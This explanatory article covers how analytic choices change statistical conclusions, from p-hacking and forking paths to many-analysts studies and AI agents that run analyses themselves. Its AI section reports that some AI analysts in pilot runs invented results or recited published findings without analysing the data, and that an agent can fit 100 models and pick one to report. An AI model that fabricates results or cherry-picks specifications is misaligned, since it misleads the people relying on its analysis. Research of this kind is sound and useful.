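# How analytic choices change conclusions: researcher degrees of freedom, many-analysts studies and AI analysts

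## How one dataset can support several answers

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices that an analyst can defensibly make when collecting, cleaning, modelling and interpreting data. They include which records to leave out, how to measure the outcome, which other variables to include, which statistical model to fit and what result will count as support. Professional custom settles some of these choices but leaves many open, and analysts who settle the open ones differently can reach different conclusions from the same data. In the best-known demonstration, 29 research teams used the same football records to test whether referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). The problem is old in economics and psychology, and it now extends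 to AI systems that receive a question, analyse data themselves and return an answer.

### A worked example

Suppose 20 pupils want evening tutoring but their school has only ten places, so it draws lots. At the end of the year all 20 sit the same exam, marked out of 100 with a pass mark of 50, and the school wants to know whether tutoring helped. The invented marks below include each pupil's score on a test taken before the tutoring began.

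| Pupil | Tutored: earlier test | Tutored: exam | Untutored: earlier test | Untutored: exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 53 | 41 | 49 |
| 2 | 44 | 46 | 43 | 39 |
| 3 | 46 | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| 4 | 48 | 54 | 47 | 56 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 49 | 48 |
| 6 | 52 | 65 | 51 | 55 |
| 7 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 49 |
| 8 | 56 | 71 | 55 | 63 |
| 9 | 58 | 62 | 57 | 52 |
| 10 | 50 | 38 (fell ill, left early) | 59 | 66 |

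One analyst drops the mark of the tutored pupil who fell ill, because half an exam does not measure what the pupil had learned. Another keeps it, because a lottery makes two groups comparable only if everyone stays in the group they drew. Both reasons are good. A choice with two or more defensible options is called a fork.

The analyst also has to choose a measure of success. Exam scores carry more information, but the pupil's next school will look at whether the pupil passed. The analyst may include the earlier test as a covariate, a variable whose influence the model takes into account, to remove differences between pupils that existed before the tutoring. Leaving it out is also sound, since the lottery evens out such differences on average. The choice of model depends largely on the measure. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation, suits scores, while logistic regression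 suits yes-or-no outcomes. Calculating the error requires further assumptions, for instance that marks vary equally widely in both groups. Finally, the analyst chooses a decision rule for turning the estimate into a verdict such as "supported" or "not supported".

A specification is one complete set of these choices, leading from the raw data to an estimate. With two options each for the exclusion, the measure (and its model), the covariate and the error calculation, this tiny study has 16 specifications. Here are two of them, each with a decision rule.

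| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Drop the pupil who fell ill | Keep all 20 pupils |
| Measure | Exam score | Pass or fail |
| Covariate | Earlier test | None |
| Model | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
| Error calculation | Equal scatter in both groups | Large-sample formula |
| Decision rule | p-value below 0.05 | Whole 95% interval above an odds ratio of 1.5 |
| Estimate | 6 points higher | Odds ratio of 4 |
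| 95% confidence interval | 0.5 to 11.5 | 0.55 to 29 |
| p-value | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| Verdict | Supported | Not supported |

Some terms in the lower rows need defining. An effect size is the magnitude of an estimated effect, here 6 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide such a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, which gives Cohen's d. In Route A, the standard deviation within each group is about 8 points, so d is 6/8, or 0.75.

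Route B expresses its effect size as an odds ratio. The odds of passing are the number of pupils who passed divided by the number who failed. Eight tutored pupils passed and two failed, so their odds were 4. Five untutored pupils passed and five failed, so their odds were 1. The odds ratio is 4 divided by 1, or 4, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. The tutored pupils' pass rate was 80% against 50%, or 1.6 times as high, so an odds ratio of 4 does not mean they were four times as likely to pass. Steinsmith (2006), in *Mischievous Odds Ratios*, complained that medical papers often confuse odds ratios with ratios of probabilities, and gave a case in which the odds ratio was 2.6 but the ratio of probabilities was 1.9.

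The standard error, 2.6 points in Route A, is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary if the school repeated the study with new pupils and the same analysis. The analyst uses the estimate and its standard error to calculate a 95% confidence interval. This procedure produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of valid uses, but that percentage does not apply to any single interval.

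*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic, which measures the distance between the data and the model's prediction, would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption of the model were correct. One of those assumptions is usually that the true effect is zero. Another, which readers tend to forget, is that nobody used intermediate results to choose which analysis to present. By convention, a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less is called "statistically significant".

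Route B's interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a pass to multiplying them by 29, so it is compatible with Route A's benefit. Its p-value of 0.17 therefore does not show that tutoring failed. The two verdicts differ much more than the evidence behind them, because the decision rule divides a continuous scale into two categories.

A single different choice can be enough to produce the conflict. Putting the sick pupil back into Route A lowers the estimate to 4 points and raises the p-value to 0.23. Leaving that pupil out but dropping the covariate keeps the estimate at 6 points but raises the p-value to 0.12. An analyst could also keep everything in Route A but require evidence of a gain of at least 3 points, on the ground that a smaller gain would not justify the cost. The result would fail that test because its interval starts at 0.5. Some choices matter less. In Route B, an exact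 calculation, which is safer with so few pupils, doubles the p-value to 0.35 but doesn't change the conclusion.

The routes disagree partly because they address different questions. The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate, and Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, in *What is Your Estimand?*, urge researchers to state it without reference to any statistical model. Route A estimates an average difference in marks among pupils who finished the exam, while Route B estimates an odds ratio for passing among everyone in the lottery. Both could be right. But fixing the estimand does not remove the problem, because the choice of covariates reverses Route A's conclusion without changing its estimand.

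### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values describe sampling uncertainty, which is how much a result would vary if someone repeated the same analysis on new data. Analytic uncertainty, which finance researchers call non-standard error, is how much the result varies across defensible analyses of the same data.

The economist Edward Leamer made a similar distinction in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983). He split the uncertainty of an estimate into a sampling part, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a misspecification part, which stays the same size however large the sample. In his example, a room of volunteers measures a coin with rulers, and their average is 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error, but Leamer thought it would be silly to add them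 instead of switching to a micrometer, because the rulers had become the main source of doubt.

The same is true of the tutoring study. If the school had 20,000 pupils with the same pattern of marks and illness, the interval would narrow to about 5.8 to 6.2 points with the sick pupils left out, and to about 3.8 to 4.2 with them included. Both analyses would then find a significant benefit, so the larger sample would settle the disagreement about significance. The 2-point gap between the estimates would remain, and the two intervals would no longer overlap.

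Leamer's misspecification part differs somewhat from analytic uncertainty. An analyst can observe analytic uncertainty by running the other analyses, but Leamer held that the data contain no information about the size of the misspecification bias, which the analyst must judge on other grounds. A narrow spread among the analyses is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because they may all share the same bias.

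Leamer's main example was the death penalty. A regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950, with all the candidate variables included, implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables had to be in the model and which were optional, and calculated the highest and lowest estimates each could reach. For a "right winger", who insisted only on the variables describing punishment, the estimates ranged from 0.86 to 22.56 murders prevented per execution. For a "bleeding heart", who insisted on the economic variables, they ranged from 12.37 murders caused to 25.59 prevented. Three of the five could find that executions increased murder. Leamer called such an inference fragile and concluded that nobody should believe it. He proposed, under the slogan "The mapping is the message", that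 researchers report how their conclusions change with their assumptions.

Economists took up only part of this advice. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, a later review of the field since Leamer's critique, credits such sensitivity analysis with a healthy but modest influence and gives more weight to better research designs, meaning real and natural experiments. The tutoring lottery is such a design. It removes one large worry, that keener pupils chose tutoring, but the analyst still faces all the forks described above.

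### Error, disagreement, drift and p-hacking

The phrase "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used it for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, and showed that this flexibility pushes the rate of false findings far above the nominal 5%. They looked at how roughly 30 articles in one journal treated reaction times that seemed too fast or too slow to be genuine. Cut-offs for "too slow" included 1,000, 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 milliseconds, as well as several based on percentages or standard deviations. They noted that none of these is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. They attributed the problem to ambiguity about the best choice combined with the desire for a significant result, and explicitly not to malice.

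Many readers still took this as an accusation. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) use simple notation to separate the honest case from the dishonest one. Let *y* be the data, φ the analyst's choices and *T* the resulting test.

- In a preregistered analysis the researcher records φ before seeing the data, and computes *T*(*y*; φ).
- In the case that worried Gelman and Loken, the researcher computes a single test, but would have made other choices had the data looked different: *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)).
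- In "fishing", the researcher computes many tests and reports the best: *T*(*y*; φ<sub>best</sub>(*y*)).

Gelman and Loken use "the garden of forking paths" to mean the set of analyses that a researcher would have run had the data looked different. A p-value depends on what would happen in hypothetical repetitions of a study, so it can be incorrect if the researcher would have analyzed different data differently, even if they ran only one test on the data they had.

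Gelman and Loken's clearest illustration is a pair of studies published in the same psychology journal in the same year. Both compared women at fertile and less fertile points of the menstrual cycle. The first compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, while the second compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. Both reported significant results. The first group called its window standard practice, and Gelman and Loken accepted that it had not run many analyses in search of a significant result. But if the data had looked different, either group could have used the other's rule and felt that it was following the literature.

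Four things can therefore lie behind a surprising result, and the tutored pupil who fell ill can illustrate all of them.

An *error* can be checked against a right answer. If the analyst types that pupil's mark as 83 instead of 38, the tutored average rises from 56 to 60.5, and anyone with the exam paper can correct the mark. In a *defensible disagreement*, one analyst planned from the start to exclude pupils who fell ill, another planned to keep them, and both followed their plans, so there is no mistake to correct. An *unconscious data-dependent choice* occurs when an analyst with no plan notices that 38 is oddly low, looks up the record, finds the note about illness and drops the pupil, but would not have looked if the pupil had scored 60. In *p-hacking*, the analyst runs all 16 specifications and deliberately reports only the one with a p-value of 0.035.

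Route A's report can read exactly the same whether the exclusion was planned, unplanned or p-hacked, but its p-value of 0.035 has its intended meaning only if the exclusion was planned.

Studies that measure disagreement between analysts cannot always separate these causes. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) lists undiscovered mistakes, vague questions, and different choices of measure and model among the sources of variation. Error probably explains some of the variation in any such study.

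### When an AI system does the analysis

An AI analyst is a language-model agent that writes and runs its own analysis code and reports a conclusion. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand. The agents decided everything else, including how to clean the data, transform variables and handle missing values, and which covariates and estimation method to use. An automated answerer lets users type a question and have such an analyst answer it. A school administrator who asks whether tutoring works gets back a verdict, an estimate and some code, but doesn't see where the analyst could have chosen differently.

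*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) argues that many empirical questions have no uniquely best specification, so even a highly capable system could not always find one. In the tutoring example, more statistical skill would not help an analyst determine whether the school cares about marks or passes.

Publishing the code is a natural safeguard, and it catches some failures. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found AI analysts that invented results, or repeated published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. Rerunning the code would expose a number that no computation had produced. This tests reproducibility, which the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. (Replicability, in the same report, requires new data.) Human research often fails this test. For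 *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Miske, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues sampled 600 papers and could obtain or rebuild data for only 182. Of the 143 they assessed, 53.6% reproduced precisely. An AI analyst that always returned working code and the data behind it would improve on that record.

Checking a choice of analysis is separate from checking that the published numbers can be reproduced. Aczel and colleagues excluded any study whose numbers they could not reproduce, then gave the data from 100 of the remaining studies to independent analysts. About a quarter of the 504 reanalyses still failed to reach the original conclusion. Similarly, Route A's code will return 6 points and 0.035 on every run, but the output doesn't show that including one more pupil gives 4 points and 0.23.

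Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) write in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that an AI analysis may use standard methods, sensible covariates and reproducible code, and still be unusual among the analyses that someone could have reported. The problem is worse because AI can try many models quickly and cheaply. In their experiments, an AI agent fitted 100 candidate models and chose one to report in roughly 15 minutes, for about $1.68. A human team that tried 100 models would remember doing so and might be embarrassed about it.

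A complete log of the agent's work would show which analyses it tried, but not the defensible ones it never considered or what it would have done if the marks had been different. That last question was hypothetical when Gelman and Loken raised it, because nobody can erase a researcher's memory of the first dataset and hand over another. With an AI analyst, anyone can test it by starting a fresh copy, giving it altered data and seeing which analyses it runs.

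## Calculations and simulations of flexible analysis

If the tutoring in the earlier example had no effect, an analyst who fixed one analysis in advance and called a p-value below 0.05 significant would still find an "effect" in 5% of such studies. A significant result when the true effect is zero is a false positive, and the threshold, α, is the false positive rate the analyst accepts. Assuming a true effect of zero makes it possible to calculate how much that rate rises when the analyst has several analyses to choose from.

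### The chance of at least one false positive

A single test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If *k* tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, they all avoid it with probability (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>

With α at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.75% for two independent tests, 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. It exceeds 50% from 14 tests onwards. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces the problem with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find a statistically significant one.

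An analyst with two exclusion rules, three models and two outcomes has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible specifications. If they were independent, the formula would give a 46% chance of at least one false positive. But all 12 use mostly the same pupils, and six share each outcome, so when chance pushes one estimate up, it usually pushes the others up too. The average number of false positives per study is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 whatever the correlation. But correlation concentrates them in fewer studies, which lowers the chance that a study has at least one. The table shows the result for 12 normally distributed estimates when every pair has the same correlation.

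| Correlation between estimates | Chance of at least one false positive | Independent tests that would give the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 13% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 |

In a real study, some analytic choices affect the results more than others. A different exclusion rule may change only a few records, whereas a different outcome replaces all the outcome data. If the exclusion rules and models made no difference and the two outcomes were unrelated, the 12 specifications would amount to two independent tests, with a false-positive rate of 9.75%. The number of specifications available to an analyst, human or AI, is therefore a poor guide to the false-positive rate unless one also knows how strongly their results are correlated.

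*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated 12 p-hacking strategies on data with no true effect. Choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes produced false positives about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts, and correlated outcomes produced fewer. Larger samples did not lower this rate, because each test has a 5% error rate at any sample size. Switching between standard tests and their alternatives raised the false positive rate only to about 7.5%, while trying 12 methods of removing outliers raised it to almost 30%. When the simulated researcher combined strategies, their effects overlapped, so removing outliers added only 3.5 percentage points at the end of a sequence of other strategies, compared with ten when used alone.

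### How large the best of many null estimates looks

An analyst may also pick the largest estimate. Suppose there are *k* independent estimates of an effect whose true size is zero, each measured in standard errors. The largest is below *x* only if all *k* are, which has probability *F*(*x*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where *F* is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected maximum is then 1.54 standard errors for *k* = 10 and 2.51 for *k* = 100. If the analyst would welcome an effect in either direction and picks the estimate furthest from zero, its average absolute size is 1.88 standard errors for *k* = 10 and 2.75 for *k* = 100.

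The standard error in Route A of the tutoring study was 2.6 points. If the tutoring had no effect, the largest gain found in ten independent analyses would average 4 points, and the largest in 100 would average 6.5, slightly more than the 6 points that Route A reported. The first ten analyses produce most of this exaggeration, since going from 10 to 100 adds only about one standard error.

Correlation between estimates also reduces this bias. If every pair has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because the analyst can exploit only the chance variation that differs between specifications. At a correlation of 0.8, the average bias is 0.69 standard errors for the best of 10 estimates (1.8 points in the tutoring study) and 1.12 for the best of 100 (2.9 points).

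### The 2011 simulations

Simmons and colleagues applied this reasoning to common practices in experimental psychology. Their basic simulated experiment had two groups of 20 people and no true effect. For each kind of flexibility, they generated 15,000 random samples and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Flexibility | What the simulated researcher could do | False-positive rate |
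|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Test two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size | Test 20 people per group, then add 10 per group and test again if the result was not significant | 7.7% |
| Covariate | Ignore gender, adjust for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three conditions, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
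| Outcome and sample size | Both of the above | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and covariate | All three of the above | 30.9% |
| All four | Everything above | 60.7% |

Each freedom looks modest alone, but combining three outcome tests, two sample sizes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons of conditions gives 72 analyses. If these were independent, the false-positive rate would be 97.5%. The simulated rate was 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would give. Tightening the significance threshold to 0.01 reduced the rate for a researcher who used all four freedoms, but only to 21.5%. Simmons and colleagues thought their figures might be too low because they had left out many common choices, such as whether to exclude participants.

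The sample-size row is a mild case of optional stopping, in which a researcher tests repeatedly as data come in and stops once the result is significant. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* explains the effect by imagining many laboratories that each test eight observations when no effect exists. About 5% of them get a false positive and stop. The rest add four observations and test again, and some of them get a false positive too. The laboratories that stopped don't retest their results, so the total number of false positives can only rise.

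Testing more often during data collection raises the false-positive rate considerably. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who started with 10 people per group and could add up to 40 more. Testing after every additional person per group gave a false-positive rate of 22.1%, while testing after every 20 gave 12.7%. Starting with 20 people per group lowered these rates to 16.3% and 10.4%. Stefan and Schönbrodt note that, in theory, a researcher with unlimited resources would always reach significance eventually.

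Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show what such freedom could produce. They randomly assigned students to hear either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, "Kalimba", then asked for their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who heard the Beatles song had a mean age of 20.1 years, compared with 21.5 for those who heard "Kalimba" (p = 0.040). The effect cannot be real, because a song cannot change anyone's date of birth, but the short report described a real randomised experiment and a legitimate statistical test.

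The short version met the reporting standards of the time, but it left out details that appeared in the full report. The study had included 34 students, not 20, and a third group had listened to a children's song, "Hot Potato". The researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop collecting data. They had also asked about many other things, including political orientation, the square root of 100 and which Canadian quarterback had won an award. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

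In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2017) recalled that they and many colleagues had dropped outcomes, conditions or participants to reach significance. Everyone knew this was wrong, but they had thought it about as serious as jaywalking until the simulations suggested it was more like bank robbery.

The 60.7% is the false-positive rate for a researcher who studies a non-existent effect and uses all four freedoms, not the share of published findings that are false. The same flexibility also makes real effects easier to detect, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out. In one of its illustrations, p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 10% but also raises the chance of detecting a real effect from 20% to 40%. If half of all tested effects are real, 20% of significant findings are false with or without p-hacking.

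That compensation has a limit, because the chance of detecting a real effect cannot exceed 100%. Under the same assumptions, a false-positive rate of 60.7% would make at least 38% of significant findings false. Mild flexibility may do little to increase the share of a field's findings that are false, but the full combination does harm unless almost every tested effect is real. Even when an effect is real, choosing the largest estimate exaggerates its size.

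### Why a single test can have the same problem

These calculations also explain why error rates rise in Gelman and Loken's garden of forking paths, where a researcher may run only one test.

If no effect exists and a whole study is repeated many times, including the choice of test, p-values should fall below 0.05 in 5% of the repetitions. When researchers choose the test based on the data, they use different tests in different repetitions, and they tend to choose one that picks up the chance patterns in that dataset. More than 5% of the repetitions then produce significant results.

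Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an imaginary study in which Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test with questions about either health care or the military. The researcher's theory is that context matters, so Democrats should do better on the health care questions and Republicans on the military ones. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher can also leave out people who support neither party, or compare them with everyone else. Each result would support the theory, and each analysis would look like the natural one.

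In a simplified version, context has no effect, and the researcher plots the results for men and women separately, then tests only the group with the stronger pattern. If the two groups' results are independent, that test is significant in 9.75% of studies, the same rate as if the researcher had run both tests and reported the better one. The rate would stay at 5% if the researcher chose the group by tossing a coin. Looking at the data first raises it because the researcher then picks the result that is more likely to be significant.

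In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman (2018) published an objection from Michael Wiebe, an economics student, who asked whether the example was simply multiple testing, with a researcher running many regressions and reporting the significant ones. In the simplified version, however, the error rate rises even though the researcher never runs the second test.

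Beall and Tracy, who ran the first of the two fertility studies described earlier, raised a different objection. They said they had set out to test exactly the hypothesis they reported, that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but noted that a result for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory, since a hypothesis stated in words can correspond to many statistical tests.

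A researcher could claim that they would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, and if that is true, the p-value is valid. Gelman and Loken found this claim implausible for the studies they examined, partly because researchers with such a fixed plan could have registered it in advance. But their argument depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw, and a published paper rarely contains enough evidence to settle that. The argument also gives no estimate of how wrong a p-value may be.

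The most sympathetic reply is that scientists ought to learn from their data. If only pink had shown a pattern, a paper about pink would have been the right one to write. Gelman and Loken largely agree, and say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance. But a researcher who takes this position can no longer claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Simmons and colleagues also defend exploration, if researchers label it as such or follow it with an exact replication.

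A replication can severely test a finding. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. They then fixed their analysis and collected a large new sample before publishing. The new study had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance if the original estimate was right, but its p-value was 0.59.

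### Asking one dataset many questions

Gelman and Loken's researcher makes a choice after looking at the data. A working analyst may do this dozens of times, using each result to choose the next analysis. Computer scientists call this adaptive data analysis. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) studied how many questions chosen this way an analyst can answer accurately from one dataset. In their framework, a question, or query, is a request for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of pupils who pass.

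An analyst who writes down all the questions in advance can accurately answer a very large number of them with a modest dataset. With *n* records and *m* questions, the chance that at least one answer is wrong by more than τ is at most 2*m*·exp(−2*n*τ²). To be 95% sure that every answer is within 0.05 of the truth, the analyst needs about 2,100 records for 1,000 questions and only about 3,500 for a million.

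That result no longer holds when the analyst uses earlier answers to choose later questions. Dwork and colleagues give an example made entirely of noise, in which a dataset contains 100 unrelated measurements for each person, all with a true average of zero. The analyst checks whether each sample average is positive or negative, then builds a combined score by adding the measurements with positive averages and subtracting those with negative ones. The score's true average is also zero, but in the same sample its average comes out about 8 standard errors above zero, because the chance deviations add up instead of cancelling out. Picking the largest of 100 separate null estimates would give an average of only 2.5 standard errors above zero.

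The usual protection is to set aside part of the data, called a holdout, and use it to check what the analyst finds in the rest, called the training set. This works once, but if the analyst uses the result to decide what to try next, later findings depend on the holdout too, and it is no longer an independent test. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Kaggle's prediction competitions, where entrants can submit many models and see each one's score on the same test set. When the organisers then score the models on unused data, they often find that the models have overfitted, meaning that they have picked up chance patterns in the test set.

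In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who used the same holdout data to build a classifier and to test it. They created 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst kept attributes whose correlations with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. The holdout accuracy was misleading because the analyst had already used the holdout set to select the attributes.

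Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, lets the analyst explore the training set freely but access the holdout only through the algorithm. For each finding, it compares the training-set average with the holdout average.

- If the two are close, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns that the finding held up but sees nothing else about the holdout.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of failures. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

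The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical condition designed to protect people's records. It requires that changing any one record barely alters the probability of any output. Overfitting relies on the peculiarities of particular records, so an analyst who can learn very little about any single record has little opportunity to overfit.

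In the noise simulation, Thresholdout estimated the classifier's accuracy to within the 0.04 threshold. In a second simulation, in which 20 attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of findings the algorithm can check provably grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of failures grows more slowly than the square of that size. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of adaptive questions a dataset supports without such protection is roughly proportional to its size.

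The guarantee requires far more data than the simulation used. Under the theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), answering 1,000 questions to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires a holdout of almost seven million records, even with a budget of one failure. The simulation worked with 10,000 records because it used looser settings than the proof requires, so its success is encouraging evidence but not a guarantee.

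A reusable holdout also does not resolve disagreements between defensible analyses. In the version of the tutoring study with 20,000 pupils, leaving out the sick pupils gave a gain of 6 points and including them gave 4. Both figures would pass a holdout check, because both describe the population accurately. The check detects patterns that exist only in the sample, so researchers would still have to choose the estimand themselves.

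### The behaviour that simulations have to assume

Every simulation described here depends on an assumption about what the researcher does. For optional stopping, Simmons and colleagues' main scenario allowed one extra batch of data, while Stefan and Schönbrodt cite simulations in which the researcher checks the results after every participant, up to a sample of 1,000. In their own simulations, Stefan and Schönbrodt made assumptions they judged plausible, such as that researchers know only a few methods for handling outliers and do not write scripts to run through every option. An AI analyst could easily know more methods and write such scripts.

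Surveys give some guidance about what human researchers do. Stefan and Schönbrodt report that in one survey more than 60% admitted to reporting outcomes selectively, and 38.2% to deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results. But the figures depend heavily on the question. For optional stopping, Simmons and colleagues cite an admission rate of about 70% from an early manuscript of that survey, whereas Stefan and Schönbrodt cite 15.6%, probably for a narrower question. Admitting to a practice at least once also doesn't show how often a researcher used it or how many alternatives they tried.

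In the small example with 12 specifications, the results depend on how analysts choose among them. If all analysts use the same specification, chosen in advance, they get the same answer and have a false-positive rate of 5%. If each picks a specification at random without looking at the data, their answers will differ, but each still has a false-positive rate of 5%. If each tries all 12 and reports the best, the rate is 19% at a correlation of 0.8, and they may all agree on the same false result. The list of options is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to predict how much analysts will disagree or how often they will be wrong.

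## Human teams given the same data

The organisers of a many-analysts study give the same data and question to independent analysts, who work alone or in small teams, and compare their answers. This lets the organisers observe analysts' choices instead of assuming them. Nobody knows the true answer in most of these studies, so they cannot show who is right, but they do show how much trained analysts' answers differ when the analysts have little to gain from finding an effect.

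The organisers decide how many analytic choices to leave to the teams. Some fix the outcome and the main explanatory variable, so that teams differ only in how they clean and model the data. Others provide a large dataset and a sentence stating what to test, and let each analyst decide how to interpret it.

### Red cards and brain scans

The red-card study was the first of its kind. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) obtained records from a sports statistics company on 2,053 footballers who played in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13. The records gave the number of games and red cards for each of 146,028 player–referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question graded the players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. The 29 teams (61 analysts) therefore all had the same outcome and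 main explanatory variable. They chose the exclusions, the covariates, the model and a way to account for the same players and referees appearing in many pairs.

The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, and their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A value above 1 means more red cards for darker-skinned players. Because red cards are rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities, so the median estimate amounts to roughly 31% more red cards for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest.

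That range makes the teams look further apart than most of them were. The two highest estimates, 2.93 and 2.88, were very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.11 to 78.66 and 1.03 to 11.47. The next highest estimate was 1.71, and the middle 15 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.21 and 1.39.

All 20 significant results were positive, and the other nine teams found no significant relationship. Significance depended on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. One team's estimate of 1.03 was significant because its interval was narrow (1.01 to 1.05), while the largest estimate was not significant. A significant result did not establish that referees were biased, because the data could not separate bias from differences in how players behaved. When Silberzahn and colleagues surveyed the analysts at the end, 78% agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown, more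 than agreed with any other statement.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave teams a more technical problem in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people who had performed a task involving decisions under risk. The teams could start from the raw scans or a version the organisers had processed. Each team then answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to a particular feature of the task.

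No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. According to the summary in *Same data, different conclusions* (Schweinsberg, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), 84.3% of teams reported significant support for one of the nine hypotheses, and 94.3% reported null results for three others. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% of teams reported significant support. Yet when the organisers combined the teams' results in a meta-analysis, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams converted their brain maps into yes-or-no answers.

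One way to compare such splits is to calculate the chance that two randomly chosen teams reached different verdicts. With two possible verdicts, the maximum is about 50%. The chance was between 34% and 47% for the five contested brain hypotheses, 11% for the three that almost every team rejected, and 44% for the red cards when verdicts are classed as significant or not significant.

### When analysts also choose the measures

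The organisers of both studies had already narrowed the question. A researcher studying whether referees treat players differently by race might have looked at yellow cards, offside calls or stoppage time instead of red cards. Schweinsberg and colleagues argued that the red-card study had therefore underestimated how much researchers' decisions matter, and they let the analysts in their own study choose the measures.

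Their data came from Edge, an invitation-only online forum for scientific debate. The dataset contained 7,975 comments, with almost four million words, by 728 contributors, 128 of them women. Analysts tested the hypotheses that a woman participates more actively in a discussion when more women are present and that higher-status participants are more verbose. They had to decide how to measure status and verbosity. For status, some used academic job rank, while others used citations, the rank of the contributor's university or a combination. Verbosity could mean the number of words in a comment, the number of characters, or the number of conversations a person joined in a year.

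The analysts worked on a platform that recorded every command they ran and prompted them to give their reasons and the alternatives they had rejected. Of the 49 people who submitted work, only 23 supplied sufficiently detailed reports with reproducible code. Reviewers then removed eight analyses that contained errors, leaving 29 analyses by 19 people. No two analyses of the same hypothesis used the same specification. For the first hypothesis, the smallest sample was 36 and the largest was all 7,975 comments.

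Here the analysts reached opposite conclusions. Nine of the 14 analyses of the first hypothesis found significant support, but three found a significant effect in the opposite direction. For the second hypothesis, four of the 14 analyses that gave a direction for the effect found significant support, three found a significant opposite effect and seven found no significant effect. If these three outcomes count as different results, two randomly chosen analysts would have disagreed 56% of the time on the first hypothesis and 67% of the time on the second.

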